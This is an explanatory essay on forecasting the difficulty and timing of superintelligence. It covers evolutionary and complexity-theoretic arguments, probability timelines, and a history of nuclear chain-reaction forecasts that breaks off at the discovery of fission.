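# Forecasting How Hard Superintelligence Will Be to Build

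## What is granted and what remains unknown

A superintelligence is an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans, or large organisations of humans, at almost all cognitive tasks, from proving theorems to running a company. Nobody has built one. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good called such a system an "ultraintelligent machine" and expected it to be the last invention humans would need to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom returned to the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

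Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a weaker notion than superintelligence, is AI that roughly matches humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. Writers often use the two terms interchangeably, which *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) criticises. This is a serious problem for forecasting because most older forecasts are about AGI, and the step from AGI to superintelligence might take months or decades.

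How big that step is depends on the definitions one uses. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines AGI as AI that matches the median human on most cognitive tasks. Its superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The date keeps the experts from building a superintelligence to solve the problem for them. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it is neither AGI nor superintelligence because it does only one thing. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, defines superintelligence less demandingly, as AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Some forecasters focus on a level just short of that, "top-expert-dominating AI", which *Artificial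 General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes as AI that matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

None of these borders is sharp. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside and superintelligence to the clear air above it. Hikers can't say which step took them into the cloud, but they later agree that they have come out above it. The terms are useful for planning while such systems are still far off, but they work badly for classifying systems near the boundary. By early 2026, people were already arguing over whether existing systems counted as AGI.

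### Four claims

Someone who calls superintelligence "possible" may mean any of these:

- No law of nature or mathematics forbids it. This is feasibility in principle.
- Humans could build it.
- We know roughly what building it takes.
- It will arrive by a certain date.

People can be sure that no law of physics forbids something without knowing how hard it will be or when it will happen. Physicists were in this position for decades with atomic energy. A forecast of the date needs the most support, because even someone who knew exactly how much computation and how many new ideas separate present AI from superintelligence would still have to guess how fast companies will spend and whether governments will let them.

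Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, asked how much more capable than humans AI could become and how much time and what resources it would need to get there. Sotala found considerable room above human ability but no useful lower bound on the time. A rise to dominance within days or weeks remained plausible, though the paper did not show that it will happen.

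### The argument that no law forbids it

*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (AI Impacts, 2022) makes the case that superhuman AI is feasible in principle. The argument starts from the human brain, a physical object that already has human-level intelligence. No single person can do every job as well as the best person at it, so AI Impacts takes all human brains together and counts, for each task, only the cost of the person who does it.

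AI Impacts knows of no reason to think that human brains are near the limit of possible intelligence. Humans can already play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no machine can play it better, but there is plenty of room to play Go better than humans do. Even where human decisions are about as good as possible, a machine might do the same work faster or more cheaply. AI Impacts acknowledges that it has seen no careful accounting of how much room for improvement there is across tasks.

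Machines also have advantages over brains. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Nerve signals travel at hundreds of metres a second, while light in an optical link can travel at 300 million. The skull limits the size of a brain, but a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Software is far easier to copy and edit than a brain.

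AI Impacts concludes that superhuman AI is very likely to be physically possible. By "superhuman" it means AI systems that together reach human level at virtually all tasks and go well beyond it at some, which is less than superintelligence. The argument also applies fairly well to superintelligence, since speed, size and copying would help with almost any task. Many people accept the conclusion, whatever they think about when such AI will arrive. Others deny it, including Landgrebe and Smith (2026), who argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible because nobody can obtain an adequate model of anything as complex as a human being in an open environment.

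### From possible to buildable

AI Impacts uses Niagara Falls to illustrate two obstacles that can make a physically possible thing hard to build. The exact sequence of arrangements the water passed through over the last ten minutes is possible, since it just happened, but nobody may ever be able to make a waterfall repeat it. The first obstacle is that nobody can compute the position of each drop from the description "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago", even though only one arrangement of water fits it. The second is that a builder who knew the positions would still need to place the water more precisely than any tool allows, and small errors would grow until the copy was very different from the original.

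AI Impacts' other example, reversing a hash function, is purely computational. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string of fixed length. Computing the output is easy, but finding an input that produces a given output can be practically impossible, even though one must exist because the output came from one. If the output is 256 bits long and trial and error is the only method, the search takes on the order of 2^256 attempts, or about 10^77, although checking a proposed answer takes a fraction of a second.

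Neither obstacle seems to apply to superhuman AI, according to AI Impacts, so it treats physical possibility as strong evidence that humans can build it. One possible reason is that each example allows only one outcome out of a vast number (one history of the water, or one input in 10^77), while an AI developer can use any design that performs the tasks and doesn't have to reproduce a particular brain. AI Impacts adds that existing AI already does many human-like things, so it would be odd if further progress required methods so different as to be out of reach. This point has grown stronger since 2022. For example, Genewein and colleagues list among recent AI results a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow under an outside force. Still, even if many designs would work, they could all be far beyond current AI, and this reasoning does not show how far.

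In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) accept, at least for the sake of argument, that the mind is a form of computation, but reject the inference that people can therefore build one. In their proof, an engineer has perfect data on how humans behave in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, present or future. The engineer must find a program of limited size that picks human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance would. Van Rooij and colleagues derive that this task is NP-hard. Most computer scientists believe that no method can solve NP-hard problems in reasonable time once they grow large.

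Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the gap in the proof. The proof concerns a learner that must cope with every source of data that a computer could efficiently sample, including sources that nobody can learn from, such as the outputs of a cryptographic hash function. Human behaviour is only one of these sources, and it is highly structured. If photographs took the place of behaviour, the same proof would show that no machine can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, a standard collection, which neural networks have been doing since 2012. Guerzhoy does not claim that AGI is learnable, and nobody has proved that it is. But the objection is sound, so superhuman AI can probably be built, though how hard that will be is unknown.

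### What "difficulty" covers

Difficulty is what it takes to build something, starting from present knowledge. It has several components, which need not rise or fall together. Missing ideas, usually called breakthroughs, are discoveries without which more of the same work will not reach the goal. Computation is the amount of processing needed, which requires chips and electricity. Money pays for all of this. More money can also shorten the calendar time, but only partly, because researchers must wait for a training run or an experiment to finish before they can learn from it.

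Genewein and colleagues discuss possible obstacles under each of these headings. Current methods may hit a ceiling, chip production may fall behind, further growth may stop paying for itself, and even fully automated research would have to wait for experiments to finish. They do not think anyone can reliably say today how much these obstacles will matter.

AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter worked out in the 2000s. The agent considers every environment that a computer program could generate, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. The specification is complete and needs no further ideas, but it is incomputable, meaning that no computer of any size can run it exactly. Engineers can only approximate it, and a good approximation that runs on real hardware would require new ideas.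 Ideas and computation can therefore partly substitute for each other, since a better algorithm can save computation and a great deal of computation can sometimes make up for the lack of a better algorithm.

Waiting can also reduce how much money a project needs. If the computing cost of a given piece of AI work falls fourfold a year, which Genewein and colleagues consider a conservative rate, then work that costs $1 billion today will cost about $250,000 in six years. A project that only the richest companies can afford now may therefore be affordable to a university department within a decade.

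Forecasts often cover only some of the components. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. His prediction, which Ord's essay for Forethought quotes, covers computation, money and time but doesn't mention ideas that may still be missing. Someone who believes a breakthrough is still needed can accept his estimates of chips and money but reject his dates.

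### Dates as probabilities

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date when a given level of AI arrives. The forecaster spreads 100 percentage points over all future years, with some left for "never". The chance that the AI arrives by a given year is the sum of the points from today through that year. The median is the year in which that sum reaches 50%.

Uncertainty about how hard superintelligence is to build makes its arrival date uncertain too. Suppose computation were the only obstacle. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. If superintelligence needs *R* times today's effective compute, it arrives in log₁₀ *R* years, which is three years if *R* is a thousand and nine if *R* is a billion. If growth slowed to fourfold a year, the waits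 would be about five and fifteen years. A forecaster who cannot choose between these values of *R* or these growth rates is left with a range of three to fifteen years. The range is wider still if new ideas are also needed, because they follow no trend that anyone can extrapolate.

A single date leaves out most of a forecaster's uncertainty. Suppose two forecasters both give 2040 as their median. The first is almost certain that superintelligence will arrive between 2038 and 2042. The second puts 20% on the next two years and spreads the remaining probability over later dates, some of them past the end of the century. Anyone who hears only "2040" will think they agree, although the second sees a serious chance that superintelligence will arrive within a new government's first term.

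Real forecasts look more like the second kind. Ord's essay for Forethought reproduces an early 2026 probability curve from Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaked in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median was 2030. About 10% of the probability fell within one year and another 10% lay more than 25 years away. He gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later, so an official who planned only for the most likely term would cover about a third of the probability.

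Such curves also change over time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors gave a 35–65% chance that AI of this kind would arrive before 2028. In an interview that month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gave a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows development.

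People with late medians also allow for early arrival. Ord's median for AI capable enough to take over the world is 2038, but in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord could not rule it out within nine months. The researcher Ege Erdil has a median of 2040 for full automation. But in a debate with Kokotajlo, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI research done by AI will speed itself up enough to produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. Full automation and outdoing every expert are slightly different events, so the two figures cannot be combined into a single forecast. Still, a minister who heard only Erdil's median would not know about the one-in-five chance of such systems within little more than two years.

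## The brain and evolution as evidence of difficulty

The human brain shows that human-level intelligence is possible. Some writers think the way it evolved is also evidence about how hard such intelligence is to build. Natural selection has no foresight, and it produced the brain by keeping whichever variations happened to leave more descendants. If such a crude process could do this, they argue, skilled engineers should manage it too, and fairly soon.

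In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), the roboticist Hans Moravec conceded that after thirty years of effort, human performance in most areas seemed as far off as ever. He was still confident that machines could reach it, because evolution had produced several intelligent animals, much as birds had shown that flight was possible before anyone built an aeroplane. He thought computers needed to become about a million times more powerful. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a reply from the computer files of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disputed this. The reply argued that the ideas of the day might not be enough even with a billion times the power, and that existing computers could reach human level if someone programmed them well enough. Both sides believed that such machines were possible, but they disagreed about whether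 computation or ideas were missing, and the existence of brains does not settle that question.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), gave the argument two premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence by mechanical, non-miraculous means.
2. If evolution can do that, humans can probably produce human-level AI before long.

Few scientists would dispute the first premise, so the argument depends on the second. Even if the argument works, it applies only to human-level AI, because evolution has never produced a superintelligence. To extend it to superintelligence, Chalmers argues, as AI Impacts does, that human brains are probably far from the limits of what is possible.

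### Clever engineers or fast computers

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, separate two versions of the argument. The argument from problem difficulty has four steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce, meaning that no extraordinary luck is necessary.
3. If it is non-hard for evolution, human-level machine intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers.
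4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably build it before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps steps 1 and 2 but relies on genetic algorithms rather than clever engineers. These are programs that generate many candidate designs, test them, keep the best and vary those again. The argument adds the premise that computers will soon be fast enough to carry out, on a human timescale, as much selection as it took to produce humans.

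Shulman and Bostrom point out that step 3 needs support from outside biology, because evolution's success does not show how good AI researchers are. Someone who already believed that researchers could solve problems far too hard for blind search would not need the evolutionary argument.

Both versions also need step 2, which looks harmless but turns out to be the weakest part.

### Why success on Earth proves so little

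Shulman and Bostrom compare two hypotheses. Under "Non-hard Intelligence", a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligent inhabitants. Under "Hard Intelligence", workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

If intelligence is easy to evolve, there are many civilisations, but if it is hard, there are very few, and almost every living planet has only simpler organisms. In either case, every civilisation finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet, so it cannot use this observation to work out which hypothesis is true.

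This is an observation selection effect, and it matters to anyone who hopes to repeat evolution on a computer. Under Hard Intelligence, a simulation of one planet would almost certainly fail, so the developer would have to simulate a vast number of them.

How much damage the objection does depends on how people should reason from the fact that they exist, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom work through the two leading approaches:

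- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells observers to reason as if they were a random sample from all observers of their kind.
- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your own existence is a reason to favour, other things equal, hypotheses on which many observers exist.

Suppose God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes in a separate numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten. Under SSA you should be about 99% confident of heads, because everyone would be in one of those rooms if the coin landed heads, but only one person in a hundred would be if it landed tails. Under SIA you should start by thinking tails 100 times as likely as heads, because it produces 100 times as many people. Your room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, which leaves you at even odds.

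The self-sampling assumption (SSA) supports the objection. Under both hypotheses, a randomly chosen civilisation would find that its own evolution had succeeded, because every civilisation's did. Humans therefore learn nothing from their own origin about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

SIA has the opposite effect. A follower of SIA who was undecided should think Non-hard Intelligence 10^1000 times as likely as Hard Intelligence, because it would produce that many times more planets with people like us. Even if biologists found evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one, this person should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that it is false. SIA therefore all but rules out extreme difficulty, but it does not favour the easiest possible evolution, because civilisations would then mostly appear early in a planet's life, and ours took about 4.5 billion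 years.

This is a strong conclusion to draw about biology without any fossil evidence. SIA also makes people certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like them, as long as they gave that possibility a nonzero prior probability. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has to use SSA instead and look for other evidence in the history of life.

### Clever animals and the age of the Earth

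Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the fact that an ability evolved on Earth is evidence that it evolves easily only if human ancestors did not need it. Echolocation in bats is an example, because humans would exist even without bats. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% of planets like ours and that it evolves on all of them. After finding it on Earth, they should consider the second hypothesis a hundred times as likely as the first.

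The same reasoning applies to clever animals outside the human lineage. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved extensive nervous systems, good memories and the use of tools. Crows and ravens, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. *A multi trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* also includes honeybees, dragonflies and spiders among animals with complex cognition.

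Biologists call it convergent evolution when separate lineages evolve the same ability. Selection effects cannot explain the intelligence of octopuses, because human existence did not depend on it. Octopus intelligence is therefore good evidence that learning, memory and tool use are not extremely hard to evolve once nervous systems exist.

How far this extends to human intelligence is less clear. Shulman's slides list three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the worm, or the step from a crow or a chimpanzee to a human may be the hard one. All of these animals may also have inherited a lucky design from the worm, a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

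Research on bird brains bears on the idea of a lucky ancestor. A report quoted by the economist Brad DeLong describes a bird with a 10-gram brain doing much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one, and says that birds and mammals evolved their regions for complex cognition independently. However, AI Impacts notes that the most abundant type of neuron in the mammalian cortex is also common in the corresponding part of a bird's brain, and that it came from an early vertebrate ancestor. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. In both cases, this shared inheritance makes the lineages less independent than they look.

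No other living species has reached human-level intelligence. This may mean that the last step is hard, or that the first species to get there stops the rest. Humans have driven all other hominids to extinction and taken over the way of life that a second tool-building species would need.

The late appearance of intelligence on Earth counts against the view that intelligence evolves easily. The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that it took about 4 billion years to evolve on a planet that can support life for roughly 5.5 billion. The time intelligence typically takes to evolve has no obvious connection to how long a planet stays habitable, so it could be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, civilisations would usually appear early, but ours appeared late. Carter concluded that the typical time is probably far longer and that most Earth-like planets never produce a civilisation.

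The same dates limit how many improbable steps there can have been. A step is "hard" if, on average, it would take longer than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson compares such steps to locks. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and we hear only about the successes. In those successes, all the hard locks take about the same time, 0.2 or 0.3 hours each, even if one of them would normally take a million years. The time left at the end is also about the same as the time between one hard lock and the next, so a lot of leftover time suggests few hard locks.

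If *n* hard steps must happen in order and each has a constant chance of happening per unit of time, the chance of completing them all within a time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*. If planets like the Earth are habitable for 5.5 billion years and the Earth has 1.1 billion left, then among those that produce intelligence, the share that do so as early as the Earth did is (4.4/5.5)^*n*, or 0.8^*n*. That is 21% for seven hard steps, about 1% for twenty and about two in ten billion for a hundred. So if intelligence required hundreds of hard steps, it is very unlikely to have evolved this early by luck.

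The dates of evolution on Earth limit the number of hard steps but not how hard any one of them was. A single step with a one-in-10^1000 chance would fit those dates as well as a much easier hard step. The possible timing of the steps does help the evolutionary argument. If there were only a few, spread over billions of years, at most one is likely to fall in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees diverged. A hard step before the first nervous systems might not matter to engineers at all. For example, if the improbable event was the origin of life, they can skip it.

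Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence under SSA is mixed and perhaps moderately supports step 2. That seems about right, though a single very hard step between chimpanzees and humans would defeat the argument.

### The cost of repeating evolution

Even if step 2 is true, the argument from evolutionary algorithms still depends on having enough computing power, and Shulman and Bostrom estimate how much. They count neurons, because testing a candidate design means simulating its brain as it develops and learns. If each of the world's insects, about 10^19 in all, has as many neurons as a fruit fly (10^5), insects have 10^24 neurons in total. They multiply this by ten to account for all other animals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, since before agriculture they had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

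Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. To run a billion years in one year, the computer has to go 10^9 times faster than life, so it must simulate the equivalent of 10^34 neurons in real time. The cost then depends on how much detail each neuron needs:

| Type of simulation | Operations per second for each neuron | Operations per second for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Models of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
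| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Neurons with realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neurons modelled in many separate parts | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44, but their inputs imply a low end near 10^34. The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, reached 10^16. Ordinary computers were taking about 6.7 years to become ten times as powerful. At that rate, reaching the printed range would take about 100 to 190 years (15 to 28 factors of ten), and reaching the corrected low end would take about 120. Buying more machines or running them longer would cover only a few of those factors of ten.

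Engineers could do much better than simply copying evolution, which was not directed at producing intelligence. Bigger brains use more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. In very dangerous environments, animals died before they could benefit from learning. Much of the selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses and parasites' ways of evading them. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. An engineer could select for intelligence directly, set a series of steadily harder tests and discard hopeless variants early. Testing a design may also take far less computation than simulating a whole life.

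However, the simulated animals would also need an environment, and simulating a physically realistic one would take a great deal of computation. Robots in the real world would not need a simulated environment, but they would learn only at the speed of ordinary life, so repeating important parts of evolution might take millions of years. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

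Shulman and Bostrom cannot say how much all this would save, and suggest it could be 5, 10 or 25 factors of ten. That range is too wide for the calculation to give a useful date. Removing 25 factors of ten from the printed low estimate leaves a million operations a second, far less than an ordinary computer could do in 2012, while removing 5 from the high estimate leaves a wait of about 150 years. They doubt that the savings would be large enough for the argument to succeed. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors based one of its several compute estimates on evolution.

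AI developers mostly train neural networks on text and other material that humans have produced, which takes less computation than simulating evolution starting from worms. This raises the question of whether a machine can learn human-like thinking from examples of human behaviour.

### The claim that learning from humans is intractable

Van Rooij and colleagues say that no engineer could use data to find a program that responds like a human in any realistic amount of time. The engineer in their proof, Dr Ingenia, has perfect data, a free choice of method and a guarantee that a suitable program exists. Her program only has to do slightly better than a random guess. If a situation allows 100 responses and 5 of them are human-like, a guess succeeds 5% of the time, so 6% might be good enough. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that since the task is intractable even under these conditions, it must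 be at least as hard in real life.

The proof uses a known result about a different problem. The solver sees a stream of examples, each with a yes-or-no label, and knows that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling these cases apart is intractable.

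Suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could give it the labelled examples and test the program it produced on new ones. If the program beat chance, a perfect predictor would have to exist, and if repeated attempts failed, a perfect predictor would almost certainly not exist. She could then quickly solve a puzzle that has no fast solution, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that her learning method cannot exist.

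They conclude from this that anything built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind or even one of its major abilities. They call existing systems "decoys" whose errors nobody can keep small. They also argue that building the mind one ability at a time would not help, because putting the pieces together would be intractable too.

Guerzhoy's main objection is that the proof covers far more than human behaviour, and he identifies the step where the proof fails. Dr Ingenia's method only has to work on human responses, but the proof gives it the labels from Hirahara's puzzle, which could follow almost any pattern. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail completely on those labels, in which case the proof doesn't reach a contradiction.

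A family of problems can be intractable even though many of its members are easy. Guerzhoy's example is a standard logic problem called SAT, which is hard in general but easy when every condition involves only two variables. A learning method can also be especially well suited to one kind of data. Convolutional networks, for example, have a structure that suits natural images, so they learn from photographs much more easily than an unguided search would. A proof that human behaviour is intractable to learn would have to describe that behaviour mathematically and show that it has no structure that a learning method could exploit in this way.

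Dr Ingenia's ideal conditions make her task easier in some ways, but having to learn any pattern at all makes it harder in another, so the ideal conditions don't show that real life must be harder either.

One possible repair relies on the fact that people can carry out algorithms, including ones whose output looks random to everybody else. Someone who encrypts a message with a secret key produces behaviour that no learner can predict without the key. Guerzhoy replies that predicting such behaviour is a contrived task for a learner, and that it is far from obvious that people can carry out every algorithm in their heads.

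*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) discusses what would follow from evolution if producing creatures with human-level language were intractable for any physical process. Evolution is a physical process and it produced us, so either the hard problems in question have fast solutions after all, which most computer scientists doubt, or humanity is the result of an exponentially unlikely event. Guerzhoy finds the unlikely event much harder to believe. But that possibility is essentially Hard Intelligence, and under SSA our existence is not evidence against it, though the evidence from octopuses and crows is, at least for the abilities they share with us.

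### What AI systems do in 2026

Dr Ingenia's standard is low enough that existing systems are easy to compare with it. Language models learn from samples of human writing. When they are given several pages of text, their continuation is far more likely than chance to be something a person might have written, since words chosen at random would make gibberish. As of 2026, they also write working software and answer questions about almost any subject. For written language, it is therefore very hard to believe van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail the standard.

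They could reply that intractability concerns how the required computation grows as situations become more complex, so success in simple situations proves nothing. This is correct, but it undermines their forecast. If everything language models now handle counts as simple, the proof does not show how complex a situation must be before the computation becomes infeasible, so it cannot rule out human-level AI in the next few decades.

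They also maintain that anyone who finds an AI system very human-like has not tested it critically enough. Careful tests do reveal mistakes that people would not make. Those mistakes show that the systems are not copies of human minds, but the proof's standard was only to do slightly better than chance. In *Shared Minds*, Tremblay (2026) disputes the idea of a sharp divide between human and artificial cognition, arguing that both seem to work through comparable mechanisms, such as associative pattern recognition. The paper is a narrative review, so its conclusions depend on which studies the reviewers chose to discuss.

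In an article from Radboud University, van Rooij's side of the debate compares AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone understood what caused them. The comparison is a good reason not to treat a language model as an explanation of the mind. But a company can build a capable system without understanding how people think, just as a sailor can use a tide table without knowing what causes the tides.

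Mathematics is a useful parallel. *Artifical intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (2024) examines the argument that finding proofs is inherently difficult because the general problem, which covers infinitely many cases, is provably complex. The paper finds little room to challenge this argument on its own terms. It also notes that automated methods had already produced several new results, and its case studies include the Robbins problem in algebra. The proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations is a much bigger example. The general complexity result was true all along, but it could not be used to predict which theorems AI would prove or when.

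Landgrebe and Smith are not persuaded by AI's rising test scores. They argue that test questions leak into the training data, many tests are badly made, and developers tune their systems to do well on them. These are real problems, but they don't explain an AI's proof of an open problem, because there was no published solution for the model to memorise.

AI's progress since 2012 therefore provides some of the outside evidence about engineers that Shulman and Bostrom said step 3 needed. But much of that progress came from learning from human writing, which contains no examples of superintelligent work to imitate. The Navier–Stokes proof suggests that AI can go beyond its examples in mathematics, where a computer can check each step of an answer, but nobody can check a ten-year plan for running a company that way.

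## The nuclear chain reaction, 1933 to 1945

For more than thirty years, physicists knew that atoms held enormous amounts of energy but did not know how to release it on demand. In 1903 Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde found that a sample of radium stays slightly warmer than its surroundings, so its atoms had to be giving off energy from some internal store. Radium was an existence proof for atomic energy, as the brain is for intelligence. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) collects scientists' predictions about this energy over the following decades, so we can compare each forecast with what its author knew at the time.

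### Forecasts without a method

Frederick Soddy, a chemist who had worked with the physicist Ernest Rutherford in Montreal, wrote in 1903 that the earth was a storehouse of explosives that might only be waiting for "a suitable detonator". He later estimated that a pound of matter could release as much energy as 150 tons of dynamite. He also saw that the decay of one radioactive atom has no effect on the next, whereas in an ordinary explosive each molecule that breaks up sets off its neighbours.

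By the early 1920s physicists could calculate how much energy a nuclear reaction would release. Francis Aston's measurements showed that four hydrogen atoms, at 1.008 units each, weigh 4.032 units, but the helium atom they could form weighs only 4. The missing 0.8% of the mass would turn into energy according to Einstein's equation E = mc². Aston worked out that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back at full speed.

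No one could tell from this when humans would control atomic energy. In 1922 the Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky said that they certainly would, perhaps soon, perhaps in a century. In 1924 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane expected it to come after travel to the moon, but the first atomic bomb preceded the first moon landing by 24 years. Rutherford told a friend in 1919 that he slept soundly, because if atoms could be made to disintegrate in this way, it would already have happened on a planet this old.

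### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In 1932 John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, working in Rutherford's laboratory in Cambridge, used a machine to fire protons at lithium nuclei and split them in two. Newspapers predicted boundless energy and the end of manual labour. On 11 September 1933, at a meeting of the British Association in Leicester, Rutherford dismissed these hopes as "moonshine".

Reports of Rutherford's exact words differ on whether he limited his claim to the methods of 1933. According to Badash and colleagues, he was describing what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". The version from *The Times* on the quotation site Today in Science History has no such condition and applies to anyone who expects power from the transformation of these atoms. The phrase "the merest moonshine" comes from *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*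 that summarised the speech. According to a 1939 biography, he added that atomic energy of commercial value would probably never come. He was right about the methods of 1933, but if he also meant that it would never be possible, he was proved wrong within about a decade.

Rutherford's physics was sound. A proton that splits a lithium nucleus releases about 17 million electronvolts, but nuclei are so small that only about one proton in 100 million hit its target. If each proton carried a million electronvolts, the machine would use 100 trillion electronvolts to release 17 million, or about six million times as much energy as it produced. Europhysics News (2011) agrees that Rutherford was right about single reactions, but adds that a chain reaction changes the situation. Each reaction produces the particles that cause the next, so nobody has to supply the energy for every projectile.

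The neutron, which Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, has no electric charge, so a nucleus does not repel it. In 1934 the Soviet physicist Lev Landau said that the problem would be solved if somebody found a reaction that neutrons start and that releases more neutrons. Rutherford came close to the same idea in January 1936, when he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity with little energy.

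Most experts did not become more hopeful. Niels Bohr, a leading atomic physicist, said in 1936 that practical atomic energy seemed more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. Shortly before the discovery of fission, an official at the US National Bureau of Standards called atomic energy "possible, but unattainable practically".

### Szilard has the idea but not the element

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had left Berlin when the Nazis took power, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper and was irritated. By his own account, he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw how Rutherford might be wrong. If an element released two neutrons each time it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. One neutron would lead to two, then four, and after 80 doublings, about 10^24.

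The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates Szilard's idea of a neutron chain reaction to 12 September 1933, the day *The Times* reported Rutherford's speech. The date is less certain than most retellings suggest. In one draft of his memoirs, Szilard could only place the speech in August, September or October. If Badash and colleagues are right, the idea also took longer than a day. They write that Szilard first visited Rutherford with a plan for a chain reaction using protons and alpha particles (helium nuclei), and thought of neutrons only later, during a walk in London. The first plan would have failed for the same reason as the accelerators, and Szilard later said that Rutherford threw him out of his office.

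When Szilard had the idea, he didn't know of any element that would sustain a chain reaction. His first choice was beryllium, because published atomic masses suggested that it was barely stable and that a neutron might easily break it apart. Physicists did not yet know these masses accurately, as a colleague explains in an interview on Web of Stories. Beryllium cannot sustain a chain reaction. Szilard nevertheless applied for a patent on the general idea in the spring of 1934, and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

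Szilard also wanted to test all 92 known elements and thought £2,000 would pay for it, but he could not raise the money. Because uranium was on the list, the search might have led to the discovery of fission several years earlier. It might also have failed, since other physicists were already firing neutrons at uranium and misinterpreting the results.

Indium, another candidate, didn't work either. In the last days of December 1938, Szilard wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent, unaware that chemists in Berlin had just found what he needed. He had taken the chain reaction more seriously than anyone else, but over five years he had become less confident in it.

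### The discovery of fission

From 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded one element after another with neutrons. The bombarded uranium gave off several new kinds of radioactivity, and researchers assumed they were creating elements heavier than uranium. Over the next few years, chemists in Berlin and Paris tried to identify the sources of as many as sixteen of these kinds of radioactivity. Much of the material they studied was debris from split uranium atoms, but nobody recognised it.

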